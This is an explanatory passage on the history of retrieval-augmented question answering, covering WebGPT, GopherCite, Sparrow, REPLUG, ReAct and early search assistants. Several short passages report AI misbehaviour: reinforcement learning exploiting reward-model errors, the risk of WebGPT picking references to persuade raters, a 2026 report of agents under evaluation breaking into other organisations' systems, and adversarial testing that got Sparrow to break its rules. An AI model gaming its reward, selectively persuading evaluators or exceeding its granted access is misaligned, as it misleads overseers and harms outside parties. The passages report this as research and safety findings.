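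"Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering" (2021) described a system that retrieved seven Wikipedia passages for each question and passed them to a language model with 486 million parameters. It had the best combined score for ELI5 on KILT, a set of tasks that share one copy of Wikipedia. The researchers then replaced the seven passages with random ones just before the model wrote its answer. The answers' ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with human answers by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. Volunteers preferred the answer from the retrieved passages in 40 percent of comparisons and the answer from random passages in 33 percent. With a setting that made the model's wording more varied, they preferred the answer from random passages more often, by 37 percent to 31 percent.

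The dataset partly explains this. At least 81 percent of the validation questions were paraphrases of training questions, so the model could answer from memory, as T5 often had on Natural Questions. The Reddit answers it learned from also shared few words with the retrieved passages, and Krishna and colleagues suspected that this taught the model to ignore the passages. Other systems may have had the same problem. On ELI5, RAG scored 14.1, while BART without documents scored 20.6.

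ROUGE-L was also a poor measure of quality. An answer that repeated the question five times scored 16.9, higher than RAG. The system's answers scored 24.4 and the longest human answer 21.2, yet volunteers preferred the human answer 68 percent of the time and the system's 14 percent. Krishna and colleagues concluded that people have to judge long answers, but their volunteers found this hard. Most were computer science students who didn't know the subjects well enough to assess technical claims, and many answers were correct in some parts and contradictory in others.

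### A browser for a language model

Nakano and colleagues built WebGPT by training GPT-3 to use a search engine much as a person does, leaving Microsoft's Bing to find the documents. They had the model collect quotations so that raters could check its answers against them. They relied on human comparisons to evaluate the model, citing problems with automatic scores.

WebGPT browses in plain text. At each step, the model receives the question, a summary of its past actions and the part of the current page that it has scrolled to. It replies with one command:

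- search Bing for a query that it writes itself;
- follow a numbered link, or go back to the previous page;
- find some text on the page, scroll up or down, or return to the top;
- quote a passage from the page;
- stop browsing, either to write the answer or to skip the question as nonsensical or controversial.

A program carries out the command and shows the model the result. The model has no memory of earlier steps apart from the summary.

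The quote command creates a reference. The program checks that the passage is on the page, ignoring capitals and spacing, and stores it with the page's title and website. Browsing ends when the model stops, uses up its actions (100 in the evaluations) or reaches a limit on the total length of its quotations. If the model has at least one quotation, it then writes the answer from the question and the quotations alone. It therefore collects its references before it writes the answer, whereas AskMSR at TREC looked for supporting documents after it had an answer.

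For example, WebGPT stored five passages from three websites to answer a Reddit question about why people decided that certain words were "bad". Its answer cited two of them, one to support the point that each word has its own history and the other for the subjects that bad words tend to refer to. Both came from the same Vermont Public Radio page, so a reader could easily check the answer but would be relying on a single source.

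Nakano and colleagues removed Reddit and Quora from the search results so that WebGPT couldn't copy answers. They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and best-of-64

GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands without training, so contractors first demonstrated them by answering questions in a graphical version of the browser, which gave them nearly the same information and actions as the model. OpenAI collected about 6,000 of these demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each. It also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a contractor read two answers to the same question with their references and chose the better one. These took about ten minutes each, so the two datasets took roughly 5,000 hours in total. Five of the 56 contractors provided about half of the data, so WebGPT learned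 the preferences of a fairly small group.

Contractors rated how trustworthy each reference was and how well each claim was supported, either by a reliable reference or by common knowledge. They did not have to research whether the claims were true. They then chose the more useful answer overall, giving the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information. Training used only this overall choice, on which two contractors agreed about 73 percent of the time.

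OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, a method called behaviour cloning. It then used the comparisons to train a reward model, which reads a question and an answer with its references and gives them a score. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a contractor would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point means 73 percent.

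The best version of WebGPT used best-of-64 sampling. The cloned model answered each question 64 times, with new searches and quotations each time, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring answer. Raters preferred this answer to a single attempt 68 percent of the time. When the cloned model was instead trained further by reinforcement learning with the same reward model, raters preferred its answers to the original cloned model's only 58 percent of the time. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggested that 64 attempts can visit many more websites and that the reward model can score each attempt after its searches are finished. Reinforcement learning also exploits errors in the reward model more easily. However, best-of-64 needs about 64 times as much computation per answer.

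### WebGPT's results

Raters preferred answers from the largest WebGPT model, which had 175 billion weights, to those of its human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, counting ties as half. A model that only imitates its demonstrators would not normally be expected to beat them, so the comparisons used in training had probably improved its answers beyond imitation.

Raters also preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. The best model by Krishna and colleagues had reached 23 percent, though with far less computation. For the Reddit test, OpenAI removed WebGPT's references, hired new raters and gave them only brief instructions. Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful, because accuracy is hard to judge without references and many Reddit answers took little effort. People on ELI5 also want original, simple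 explanations, which raters were not asked to look for.

On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, 75 percent of WebGPT's answers were true and 54 percent were both true and informative. Both figures were well above GPT-3's best in the original tests and well below the human participant's. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49 percent of the questions, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer. Nakano and colleagues attributed the improvement to Bing's filtering and their own instructions about reliable sources. The results slightly overstate WebGPT's truthfulness, because cutting its answers to 50 tokens left about 3 percent of them empty, and empty answers counted as true.

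Results on TriviaQA are some evidence that WebGPT, unlike the system in the random-passage experiment, benefited from what it retrieved. GPT-3 answered 58.7 percent of the questions correctly after a little training on the task, and 69.5 percent when it was also given WebGPT's output. On questions that did not overlap with the training set, its score rose from 39.0 to 52.4 percent. WebGPT is a version of GPT-3, so most of the gain probably came from the web.

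### Motives and warnings

The project was concerned with truthfulness from the start. Besides the suggestion from Barnes and Christiano that began the project, Nakano and colleagues acknowledge one from Dario Amodei to work on factual inaccuracy in language models. Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote *Truthful AI* with several others, commented on drafts. Nakano and colleagues also expected long-form question answering to become one of the main ways people learn about the world, and wanted to bring models up to human performance at it.

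"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" warned of four problems with its own method. The first was that the model might pick references to persuade its raters, who never saw the pages it passed over. The second was that citations might give the model undue authority, since people already tend to rely too readily on automated systems (automation bias).

The third warning was that WebGPT usually accepts a question's premise. The team tested this with about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, each phrased in sceptical, neutral and affirming ways. For example, one neutral question was whether cutting a worm in half results in two worms, and the affirming version was how many worms someone could make by cutting one. Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often. The models, particularly the larger ones, rejected the false beliefs more often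 than they endorsed them, and the phrasing had no clear effect on this. The experiment was too small to be conclusive. WebGPT also made assumptions of its own. Asked 64 times what a wedding looks like, it mentioned America in 20 answers and focused on another named culture in only four.

The fourth warning was about live web access. Nakano and colleagues saw little danger from WebGPT itself, but they argued that the burden of proving a system safe should grow with its abilities, even during training. They suggested tripwire tests to help developers detect early on when a model exploits its access. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents under evaluation had broken into other organisations' systems.

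### GopherCite's quotations

DeepMind's GopherCite searches less than WebGPT but ties each answer to an exact quotation. It sends the user's question to Google unchanged. The 280-billion-parameter model reads long stretches of the resulting pages, then writes an answer followed by a supporting quotation, which the software restricts to text that appears in the source. Without that restriction, the largest model quoted sources exactly about 75 percent of the time.

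Menick and colleagues used Gopher to generate training examples instead of paying people for demonstrations. They gave it a few examples of the format, had it generate tens of thousands of answers, and kept about 5,000 that raters judged to be good. They then trained a reward model on about 33,000 pairs of answers to predict which answer raters preferred, as in WebGPT's training, and also whether raters would find an answer plausible and supported.

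GopherCite's raters judged an answer plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in conversation, and supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer could have one quality without the other. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page that makes the same claim. Raters found this answer supported but not plausible, since it did not explain why. Asked for the day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave an exact date in 1977 but quoted lines that contain no date. Raters found this answer plausible but unsupported.

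Raters judged 80 percent of GopherCite's answers to 115 questions from Natural Questions to be both plausible and supported. The dataset's own answers and evidence scored 83.5 percent, and Fusion-in-Decoder's answers, shown with a retrieved passage that contained them, scored 58.3 percent. On 121 questions from ELI5, GopherCite scored 67 percent.

People preferred GopherCite's answers to the top Reddit answers 42.9 percent of the time, but Menick and colleagues cautioned that this figure is not comparable to WebGPT's 69 percent. They used different raters and kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, which made the human answers better than usual.

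GopherCite performed better when it could decline to answer. If the reward model's score for its best answer fell below a threshold, the system replied "I don't know". When it attempted 70 percent of the questions, more than 90 percent of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80 percent on ELI5 were plausible and supported. The reward model's score was a better basis for declining than the probability the language model assigned to its own answer.

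A model that declines questions also withholds some good answers. If GopherCite attempted 100 questions from Natural Questions, it would give about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it attempted only 70, with 90 percent success, it would give 63 good answers and 7 bad ones. The 30 refusals would prevent 13 bad answers and lose 17 good ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more harm than a good one helps. The AskMSR team had faced the same choice between answering and declining twenty years earlier.

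A threshold on this score can't catch a false answer that looks well supported. For example, GopherCite answered that Red Bull gives people wings and supported this with the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as plausible and supported, although their instructions told them to reject answers they knew to be false. Menick and colleagues noted that the training data had not covered such cases. They also thought that a system that could argue from common sense as well as quotations might avoid the problem.

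### Sparrow's evidence and rules

GopherCite can't handle follow-up questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) extended its approach to conversation and added rules for the system's behavior. The resulting system, Sparrow, started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. Sparrow shows its evidence beside the reply, whereas LaMDA gave people a link to follow.

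Sparrow drafts eight replies to each message, four of them without searching. For the other four, it writes two search queries, takes two Google results for each, and writes a reply from each result. The evidence is a fragment of the page, up to 500 characters long, around Google's snippet. Reward models then score all eight replies, and their scores also determine whether Sparrow gives evidence.

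The 23 rules include not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. To train and test Sparrow on them, the researchers gave participants one rule at a time and asked them to get the model to break it. A rule model learned from these conversations to estimate how likely a reply is to follow each rule. Sparrow ranks its replies by

score = e^P / (e^P + e^A) × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n)

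where P is the predicted human preference for the reply, A is the average preference score, and each R is the probability that the reply follows one of the n rules.

In an invented example, a reply with an average preference score that is certain to follow all 23 rules gets a total score of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A second reply has a preference score one point higher, which raises the first factor to 0.73. It is certain to follow 22 rules but has only a 1 percent chance of following the last, so the second factor is 0.01^(1/23), or 0.82, and the total is 0.60. Sparrow would choose the second reply, even though it almost certainly breaks a rule, because the formula spreads one violation over all the rules. The rules therefore influence Sparrow's choices but are not absolute limits.

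When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual reply, raters judged the reply plausible and supported 78 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a prompt-only version of Chinchilla that always searched. Sparrow's decisions about whether a reply needed evidence matched raters' judgments about 90 percent of the time. Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations.

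In a direct comparison on GopherCite's ELI5 questions, raters found 54 percent of Sparrow's answers and 59 percent of GopherCite's plausible and supported, a difference within the margin of error. They still preferred Sparrow's answers 63 percent of the time, so support was evidently not their only criterion. GopherCite had scored 67 percent on these questions in its own evaluation, so figures from different rounds of rating can differ by several points.

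Sparrow's training did not reduce violations of the rules against medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, insults and microaggressions. Glaese and colleagues thought its search results were one reason. Sparrow often found convincing pages to support medical answers, and it sometimes found pages that supported stereotypes because the researchers had not blocked web forums. To protect participants' well-being, they had also collected less data on these rules. Many raters who compared replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have chosen replies that broke them.

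A plausible answer with supporting evidence can still be wrong, so the researchers checked 100 of Sparrow's conversations themselves. They judged about 80 percent of its answers to factual questions true or mostly true. The participants were not trying to trick Sparrow, and the researchers noted that anyone who tried could easily find false answers. Participants called Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in about 70 percent of the conversations, more often than a version without search. These ratings don't show whether they trusted the right answers, which was the concern about WebGPT's air of authority.

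### Who chose the source

The three systems divided the work between the search engine, the model and the raters differently.

| | WebGPT | GopherCite | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Bing, with queries by the model, which can also follow links | Google, with the user's question | Google, with queries by the model |
| Choice of evidence | The model quotes passages before it answers | The model quotes a passage after it answers | The fragment surrounds Google's snippet |
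| Reward | Raters' preference, with instructions that stress support | Raters' preference, with separate ratings for support | Raters' preference and compliance with rules |
| Left unchecked | Contrary evidence that the model did not quote | Reliability of the source and context of the quotation | Reliability of the source and evidence outside the fragment |

WebGPT's contractors rated the trustworthiness of its references, while Menick and colleagues passed pages to GopherCite regardless of their source. This may help explain why WebGPT did much better on TruthfulQA, where 54 percent of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 22 percent of GopherCite's. But the two systems also differed in their base models, search engines and raters, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.

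None of the three rewarded a model for reporting what it believed. Glaese and colleagues borrowed the goals "helpful, honest and harmless" for AI assistants, but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. They expected that to require other techniques, such as interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

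## Retrieval by prompting a frozen model

WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow learned to answer questions from documents using thousands of human ratings. By 2022, other researchers were getting useful answers without such training. They searched for documents and put the text and the question into the input of a frozen language model, which wrote the answer. A frozen model keeps the weights from its original training.

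In few-shot prompting, the model's input, called its prompt, starts with a few worked examples of a task and ends with a new case for the model to complete. If each example contains a passage, a question and an answer, the model will usually answer the new question from the passage supplied with it. Like the reader in joint training, the model computes p(y|x,z), the probability of an output given an input and a document, but its weights stay fixed.

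### Why researchers left the weights alone

Large language models had already learned from ordinary text to use what came earlier in their input, so adding a passage to the prompt affected their answers without further training. Developers also trained models to follow instructions, which made this easier because a person could tell them to answer from the text provided.

Many of the best models were also closed. As Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) noted in *REPLUG*, people could use OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex only through an API, which accepts text and returns the model's output. Open models could still be too expensive to fine-tune. Fine-tuning BLOOM took 72 graphics processors at about $15,000 each, or more than a million dollars' worth of hardware.

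A commercial search engine can't take part in joint training. Joint training calculates how a slight change in the retriever's scores would change the answer, then makes the change that improves it. But a search engine accepts only words, and one word can't be changed gradually into another. Its ranking method is also hidden. Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, called this a "discrete bottleneck".

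People can change an index without retraining the model. Tang and colleagues give the examples of a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news. Fine-tuning a model on such text takes more compute as the text grows, and it can damage the model's existing abilities.

### Google results in the prompt

Lazaridou's team at DeepMind used Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter model on which GopherCite is based. They sent each question to Google unchanged, took the text of the top 20 pages, and cut it into paragraphs of six sentences. They then used TF-IDF to select the 50 paragraphs most similar to the question. Each prompt contained 15 examples, each with evidence, a question and an answer in that order, followed by one of the retrieved paragraphs and the new question. Putting the evidence between the question and the answer gave worse results on every dataset.

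Gopher wrote four answers from each paragraph, or 200 per question, and a scoring formula chose one. The simplest formula chose the answer Gopher gave the highest probability. This sometimes favoured an answer because it appeared in the paragraph, even if it didn't answer the question. A combined score therefore included other probabilities, such as that of the question given the paragraph and the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that link unrelated facts, such as whether a sloth could watch an episode of *Scrubs* underwater.

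| Dataset | No documents | Google, simplest score | Google, combined score | Correct evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 61.7 |
| HotpotQA | 21.2 | 26.3 | 30.3 | 54.8 |
| FEVER | 44.5 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 66.6 |
| StrategyQA | 61.0 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 80.4 |

Much of the gain came from choosing among many answers. When Gopher wrote one answer per question, Google search results raised its score on Natural Questions from 21.7 to just 23.1 percent. The best score, 38.4 percent, was still well below the 51.4 percent that Fusion-in-Decoder had reached with 770 million weights after training on the task.

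Small models gained a great deal, however. Given only five paragraphs per question, a model with 7 billion weights beat Gopher answering without documents on Natural Questions. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that searching the internet was "worth more than 273 billion parameters", the difference in size between the two. This held for questions whose answers a model can copy from a page, but on FEVER and StrategyQA, which take more reasoning, models with 1 billion weights or fewer stayed close to random guessing, with or without Google.

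They also tested whether search could keep an old model up to date. Gopher's training data ended in November 2020. On 80 questions about later events, Google search results raised its score from 15.8 to 22.4 percent (only about five more correct answers). The same system scored 28.1 percent on the full question set. They suspected that facts in Gopher's weights were competing with newer facts in the retrieved pages, as had happened with Margaret Thatcher when REALM used an updated Wikipedia.

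### One document in front of the text

Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tried the idea on ordinary text. Their prediction for the next token is

p(next token | retrieved document, text so far)

The document goes at the start of the input, followed by the text so far. As the model writes, the system searches again every four tokens, using the last 32 tokens as the query, and swaps in the new document. Searching this often worked best, but it takes a lot of computation because the model must reprocess its whole input each time the document changes. RETRO had searched only once every 64 tokens.

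Ram's team compared four retrievers on WikiText-103, a Wikipedia dataset that Khandelwal and colleagues had used for kNN-LM. BM25 beat three dense retrievers, including the averaged BERT vectors that RETRO used. None of the dense retrievers had been trained on labelled questions, and results on BEIR had already shown that dense retrievers often do worse than BM25 on material unlike their training data. The task also suits BM25 because a passage that shares rare names with the text so far is likely to contain the names that come next. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) similarly found that the benefit of retrieved text depended more on shared words than on similar meaning.

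With BM25 retrieval, the 6.7-billion-weight version of Meta's OPT predicted WikiText-103 as well as the 66-billion-weight version did without retrieval. Retrieval helped Meta's newer LLaMA models less consistently, lowering perplexity from 9.9 to 8.8 for the 7-billion-weight version but only from 6.3 to 6.1 for the 33-billion-weight version. LLaMA's training data included Wikipedia, and the larger model may have memorized more of it.

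The effect was much larger on question answering. The team gave LLaMA two passages retrieved by DPR and no worked examples. The 13-billion-parameter version's score rose from 12.0 to 31.0 percent on Natural Questions and from 54.8 to 60.1 percent on TriviaQA. The 7-billion-parameter version with passages scored 28.0 percent on Natural Questions, about twice the score of the 33-billion-parameter version without them.

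Ram and colleagues improved the choice of document by training a small model to pick one of BM25's top 16 results. They trained it to favor documents that made the real next words more probable for a frozen GPT-2. For the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, this reduced perplexity from 16.6 with BM25 alone to 15.4.

### REPLUG

Shi's team trained the retriever itself in this way. REPLUG (Retrieve and Plug) puts each retrieved document in front of a separate copy of the input, runs the frozen model on every copy, and averages the predictions:

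p(y|x) = Σ_z weight(z) × p(y | z, x)

weight(z) = e^s(z) / Σ e^s(z′)

where y is the next token, s(z) is the similarity between document z and the input, and z′ runs over the retrieved documents. This is the RAG-Token sum from 2020, but with a language model that training never changes. Running the model separately on each document also avoids the limit on input length, which was short at the time. Models with much longer inputs later became a rival to retrieval.

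As an invented example, suppose two documents have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 with the first and 0.3 with the second. The weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so the combined probability is 0.41. The weights are nearly equal because similarity scores can't differ by much. The choice of documents to retrieve therefore matters most.

To improve the selection, REPLUG's training has four steps:

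1. The retriever finds 20 documents for a stretch of text and gives each a share of probability based on its similarity.
2. The frozen model reads each document with the text and predicts the continuation, which the researchers already know.
3. Training moves the retriever's shares towards target shares, which are larger for documents that helped the model more.
4. Every 3,000 steps, the system encodes all the documents again with the updated retriever and rebuilds the index.

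The target is

target share of z = e^(p(y|x,z)/β) / Σ e^(p(y|x,z′)/β)

where β controls how strongly the targets favour the best documents. Shi and colleagues set it to 0.1. In the example, the first document's target is 0.88. Atlas's perplexity distillation, which divides the probabilities by their sum, would have set it at about 0.63. The larger difference is that Atlas also trained its reader, while only the retriever changes in REPLUG.

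The frozen model that supplied these probabilities was Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. The tuned retriever also helped other models. The table gives results for Codex, which has 175 billion weights, with ten Wikipedia documents. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

| System | MMLU | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 68.3 | 40.6 | 73.6 |
| Codex with REPLUG | 71.4 | 44.7 | 76.8 |
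| Codex with REPLUG, tuned retriever | 71.8 | 45.5 | 77.3 |

Adding documents produced most of the gain, and tuning the retriever added less than a point on each test. With 16 examples in its prompt, Codex did better on Natural Questions than Atlas trained on 64 examples, but far worse than Atlas trained on the full dataset.

They also ran a test similar to one the ELI5 system had failed, replacing the retrieved documents with random ones. Curie's predictions got worse, so the gains did depend on what the documents contained. The gains were largest on rare names, such as Li Bai, the Chinese poet.

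### Questions that need more than one search

In the systems described so far, the search query was always the user's question or the most recent text. Lazaridou's team found that this often failed on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia articles. The top 50 retrieved paragraphs contained the answer for 85 percent of the questions in Natural Questions but only 55.5 percent of those in HotpotQA. One HotpotQA question asks how Yeshahework Yilma's mother was related to the emperor of Ethiopia from 1930 to 1974. A person would first look up who the mother and the emperor were.

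Language models have trouble with questions that combine two facts, even when they can supply each fact separately. The compositionality gap is the proportion of cases in which a model gets both steps right but the combined answer wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports that Press and colleagues documented this gap in GPT-3 models in 2022 and that newer models still have it.

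Self-Ask, a method from Press and colleagues, prompts the model to write out follow-up questions before it answers. The system can send each question to a search engine (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). The second question can then use the answer to the first, which isn't possible with a single search at the start.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let the model reason more freely between searches. ReAct (Reasoning and Acting) alternates between thoughts, which are notes the model writes for itself, and actions, which a program carries out. On HotpotQA, the model could search for a Wikipedia article and see its first five sentences, look up a phrase in the article, or finish with an answer. Google's PaLM learned the format from six examples in its prompt.

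One example asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. Yao's team wrote its solution by hand, so it illustrates the method rather than PaLM's performance:

1. The first thought is a plan to find the area and then its elevation. A search for "Colorado orogeny" returns an opening paragraph about an episode of mountain building.
2. The paragraph doesn't mention the eastern sector, so the next action looks up "eastern sector" in the article. The matching sentence places it in the High Plains.
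3. A search for "High Plains" returns a note that the name can refer to two different regions.
4. The next thought chooses the region in the United States. Its article gives an elevation that rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet from east to west.
5. The last action gives that range as the answer.

A single search would probably have missed the second article, because the question never mentions the High Plains. The example also shows the model combining its own knowledge with the retrieved documents. The retrieved note doesn't specify which region is meant, but anyone who knows where Colorado is can easily choose the American one.

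The table compares ReAct with other ways of prompting PaLM. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons step by step from its weights, without searching. The majority version of this method takes the most common answer from 21 attempts.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority answer | 33.4 | 60.4 |
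| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then majority answer if it fails | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority answer, then ReAct if attempts disagree | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best trained systems | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On HotpotQA, PaLM did slightly worse with Wikipedia than without it. To find out why, Yao and colleagues examined 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each of ReAct and chain of thought. Hallucination accounted for 56 percent of chain of thought's wrong answers and none of ReAct's. But 47 percent of ReAct's wrong answers came from faulty reasoning, often because the model repeated the same thought and search in a loop, and 23 percent came from searches that returned nothing useful. The researchers had deliberately made the search tool weak to force the model to work out what to look for. Chain of thought also relied on invented facts or reasoning in 14 percent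 of its correct answers, compared with 6 percent for ReAct.

The combined methods did best. They answer from the model's weights when searching fails, or search when the model's own answers disagree with each other, which is similar to the adaptive retrieval tested on PopQA.

Later work questioned how much the thoughts contribute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's success depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the new task, and that small changes such as using synonyms could reduce it. The study used planning tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, so it doesn't show whether thoughts help a model search for facts.

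### What "RAG" came to mean

In 2022, "RAG" still referred to the trained system from 2020. Lazaridou's team used the name for one of their formulas for scoring answers, which weighted each answer by how similar its paragraph was to the question. This formula did worse than their other combined scores.

By 2026, Tang and colleagues define the term around a frozen model. Taken literally, their definition excludes the first system to have that name.

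Tang and colleagues divide current methods by who decides when to search. In a pipeline, the designer fixes the steps in advance, as Lazaridou's team did. In an agent, the model chooses during the task whether to search, what to search for and how often, as PaLM did with ReAct. Mishra and colleagues define agentic RAG by the model's control over these choices.

### Training models to use documents again

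Joint training had taught the retriever which documents helped and the reader how to use them. REPLUG trained only the retriever, so the frozen reader had no training signal that favoured a document over its own weights when the two disagreed. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear when their models relied on retrieved knowledge and when on their own. Gopher scored 61.7 percent on Natural Questions even with the correct evidence supplied, which suggests that a frozen reader could miss many answers, although strict matching probably marked some good ones wrong.

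Fine-tuning recovered part of what was lost. Yao's team collected 3,000 ReAct solutions that reached the right answer and trained smaller versions of PaLM on them. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version did better on HotpotQA than the 62-billion-parameter version did with any prompting method. Training on question-answer pairs alone helped far less. The team argued that such training teaches a model to memorise facts, whereas training on solutions teaches it to look them up.

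In 2023, researchers at Meta fine-tuned both the language model and the retriever in RA-DIT (Retrieval-Augmented Dual Instruction Tuning). They first trained the language model on instructions with retrieved passages in the input, so that it learned to use helpful passages and ignore misleading ones. They then tuned the retriever with REPLUG's method, to favor passages that made the correct answers more probable.

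Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues introduced the same year, trains a model to decide whether it needs to search. The model also learns to mark whether a retrieved passage is relevant and whether it supports what the model has just written. This comes closer than REPLUG to rewarding a model for relying on its documents.

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) introduced FLARE, which uses a frozen model's uncertainty to decide when to search. The model drafts its next sentence. If the draft contains tokens to which the model gave a low probability, the system uses the draft as a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results.

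Self-RAG and FLARE both had difficulty deciding when to search. *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) tested them on a benchmark of questions, only some of which need a search. Self-RAG made the right decision about 60 percent of the time, and FLARE about 57 percent. On questions that depend on the date, the 7-billion-weight version of Self-RAG was right only 47 percent of the time. It had learned to search for tasks that call for a lot of knowledge, which isn't the same as recognising that a fact may have changed. The paper introduced the benchmark alongside a competing method, so the benchmark may favour the distinctions that method draws.

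Self-RAG and RA-DIT change the language model's weights, so outside researchers can apply them only to open models such as Llama 2. Only the developer can train a closed model this way, and some developers later used reinforcement learning to teach their models to search.

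## Search assistants

A search assistant is a chat or search product that runs web searches and writes an answer with links to pages it found. A search engine ranks pages for people to read, while a chatbot that answers from its weights writes prose without pages to link to. WebGPT and Sparrow were research forerunners, and companies began turning the idea into public products at the end of 2022. By then researchers had been arguing for more than a year over whether search should give answers.

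### Should search give answers?

Metzler, Tay and colleagues at Google Research argued in *Rethinking Search* (2021) that people with a question would rather ask an expert than read a ranked list. Language models could write an answer, but the researchers called them dilettantes. A model learns from its training text that the sky is blue, but not which documents state this, so it can't cite them.

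They proposed dropping the index and training a "corpus model" on the relations between words and documents. The model could take either as input and produce either as output. Given a question, it would write an answer with references. Given a document's identifier, it would summarise the document or list related ones. Asked about the health benefits and risks of red wine, it would set out and cite the evidence for both, whereas a search engine returns a list of pages and an ordinary language model returns a fluent paragraph with no sign of how reliable it is. They thought a good answer would also draw on authoritative sources, cover different perspectives and use words the person understands.

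Metzler and colleagues left the hardest problems open, including how to add new documents to a trained model and how to give every page in a growing collection its own identifier. Attaching citations to finished text would be simpler than having the model cite as it writes, but the citations might not match the text. Galactica, a similar system for scientific papers released the following year, generated references to papers that didn't exist.

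In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) replied that language models learn only which words tend to go together and have no access to meaning, so the plausible text they produce may not be true. They also thought that Metzler and colleagues had misunderstood what search is for and had cited no evidence that people wanted the system they proposed. People look up facts, but they also search to explore a subject, compare options and work out what they need. An existing framework from information science distinguishes 16 such strategies, and Shah and Bender found that a program that returns one answer would serve few of them well.

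One of their examples is the query "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" Governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies all have relevant pages on the web. An answer blended from several of these pages hides the range of sources that a list of results would show. A direct answer also tends to rest on whatever the question assumes. In 2021 Google answered "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak.

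Bender described another example, from her own experience, to UW News (2022). In March 2020 she searched Google for a 24-hour nurse line for a friend and passed on a number from an extract that Google displayed. After a long wait on the phone, the friend learned that the service did not cover their medical plan. A person would have asked about the plan first, and Bender thought that a plain list of links would have made the different plans easy to spot.

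No language model wrote the extract, so the case shows the danger of separating text from its page more than a danger of language models. A program that holds a conversation could also ask which plan the friend had. Shah and Bender thought matching a human specialist here would take "science-fiction level advances". Chat assistants can now ask such questions, but they don't always do so. The eviction example is harder to rebut, because even a correct answer can hide the range of sources.

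Shah and Bender accepted that direct answers suit simple lookups, except on sensitive matters such as how much alcohol a person can drink while taking OxyContin. They expected companies to build these systems anyway, and asked them to be open about the systems' limits and sources and the commercial interests that shape the results.

### The products and the reasons for them

The companies kept the index that Metzler and colleagues had hoped to replace. They put the pages a search returned into a language model's input, as researchers were already doing with frozen models.

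Perplexity, a start-up founded in August 2022, had been building a tool for querying databases in ordinary English. Its staff also used an internal Slack chatbot that combined search with OpenAI's models. Denis Yarats, a co-founder, told IEEE Spectrum that after ChatGPT's release the team put the bot on a website in two days as "a fun demo". Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, wrote that the founders wanted to fix chatbots' inaccurate information and unclear sources. The chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, emphasized convenience more in an interview with Microsoft, whose cloud service Perplexity used. He said people only want answers, "not to sift through a bunch of links". Shah and Bender had disputed a similar view.

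You.com, a small search engine, added a chatbot with live web results and citations on 23 December 2022, and gave relevance and accuracy as reasons.

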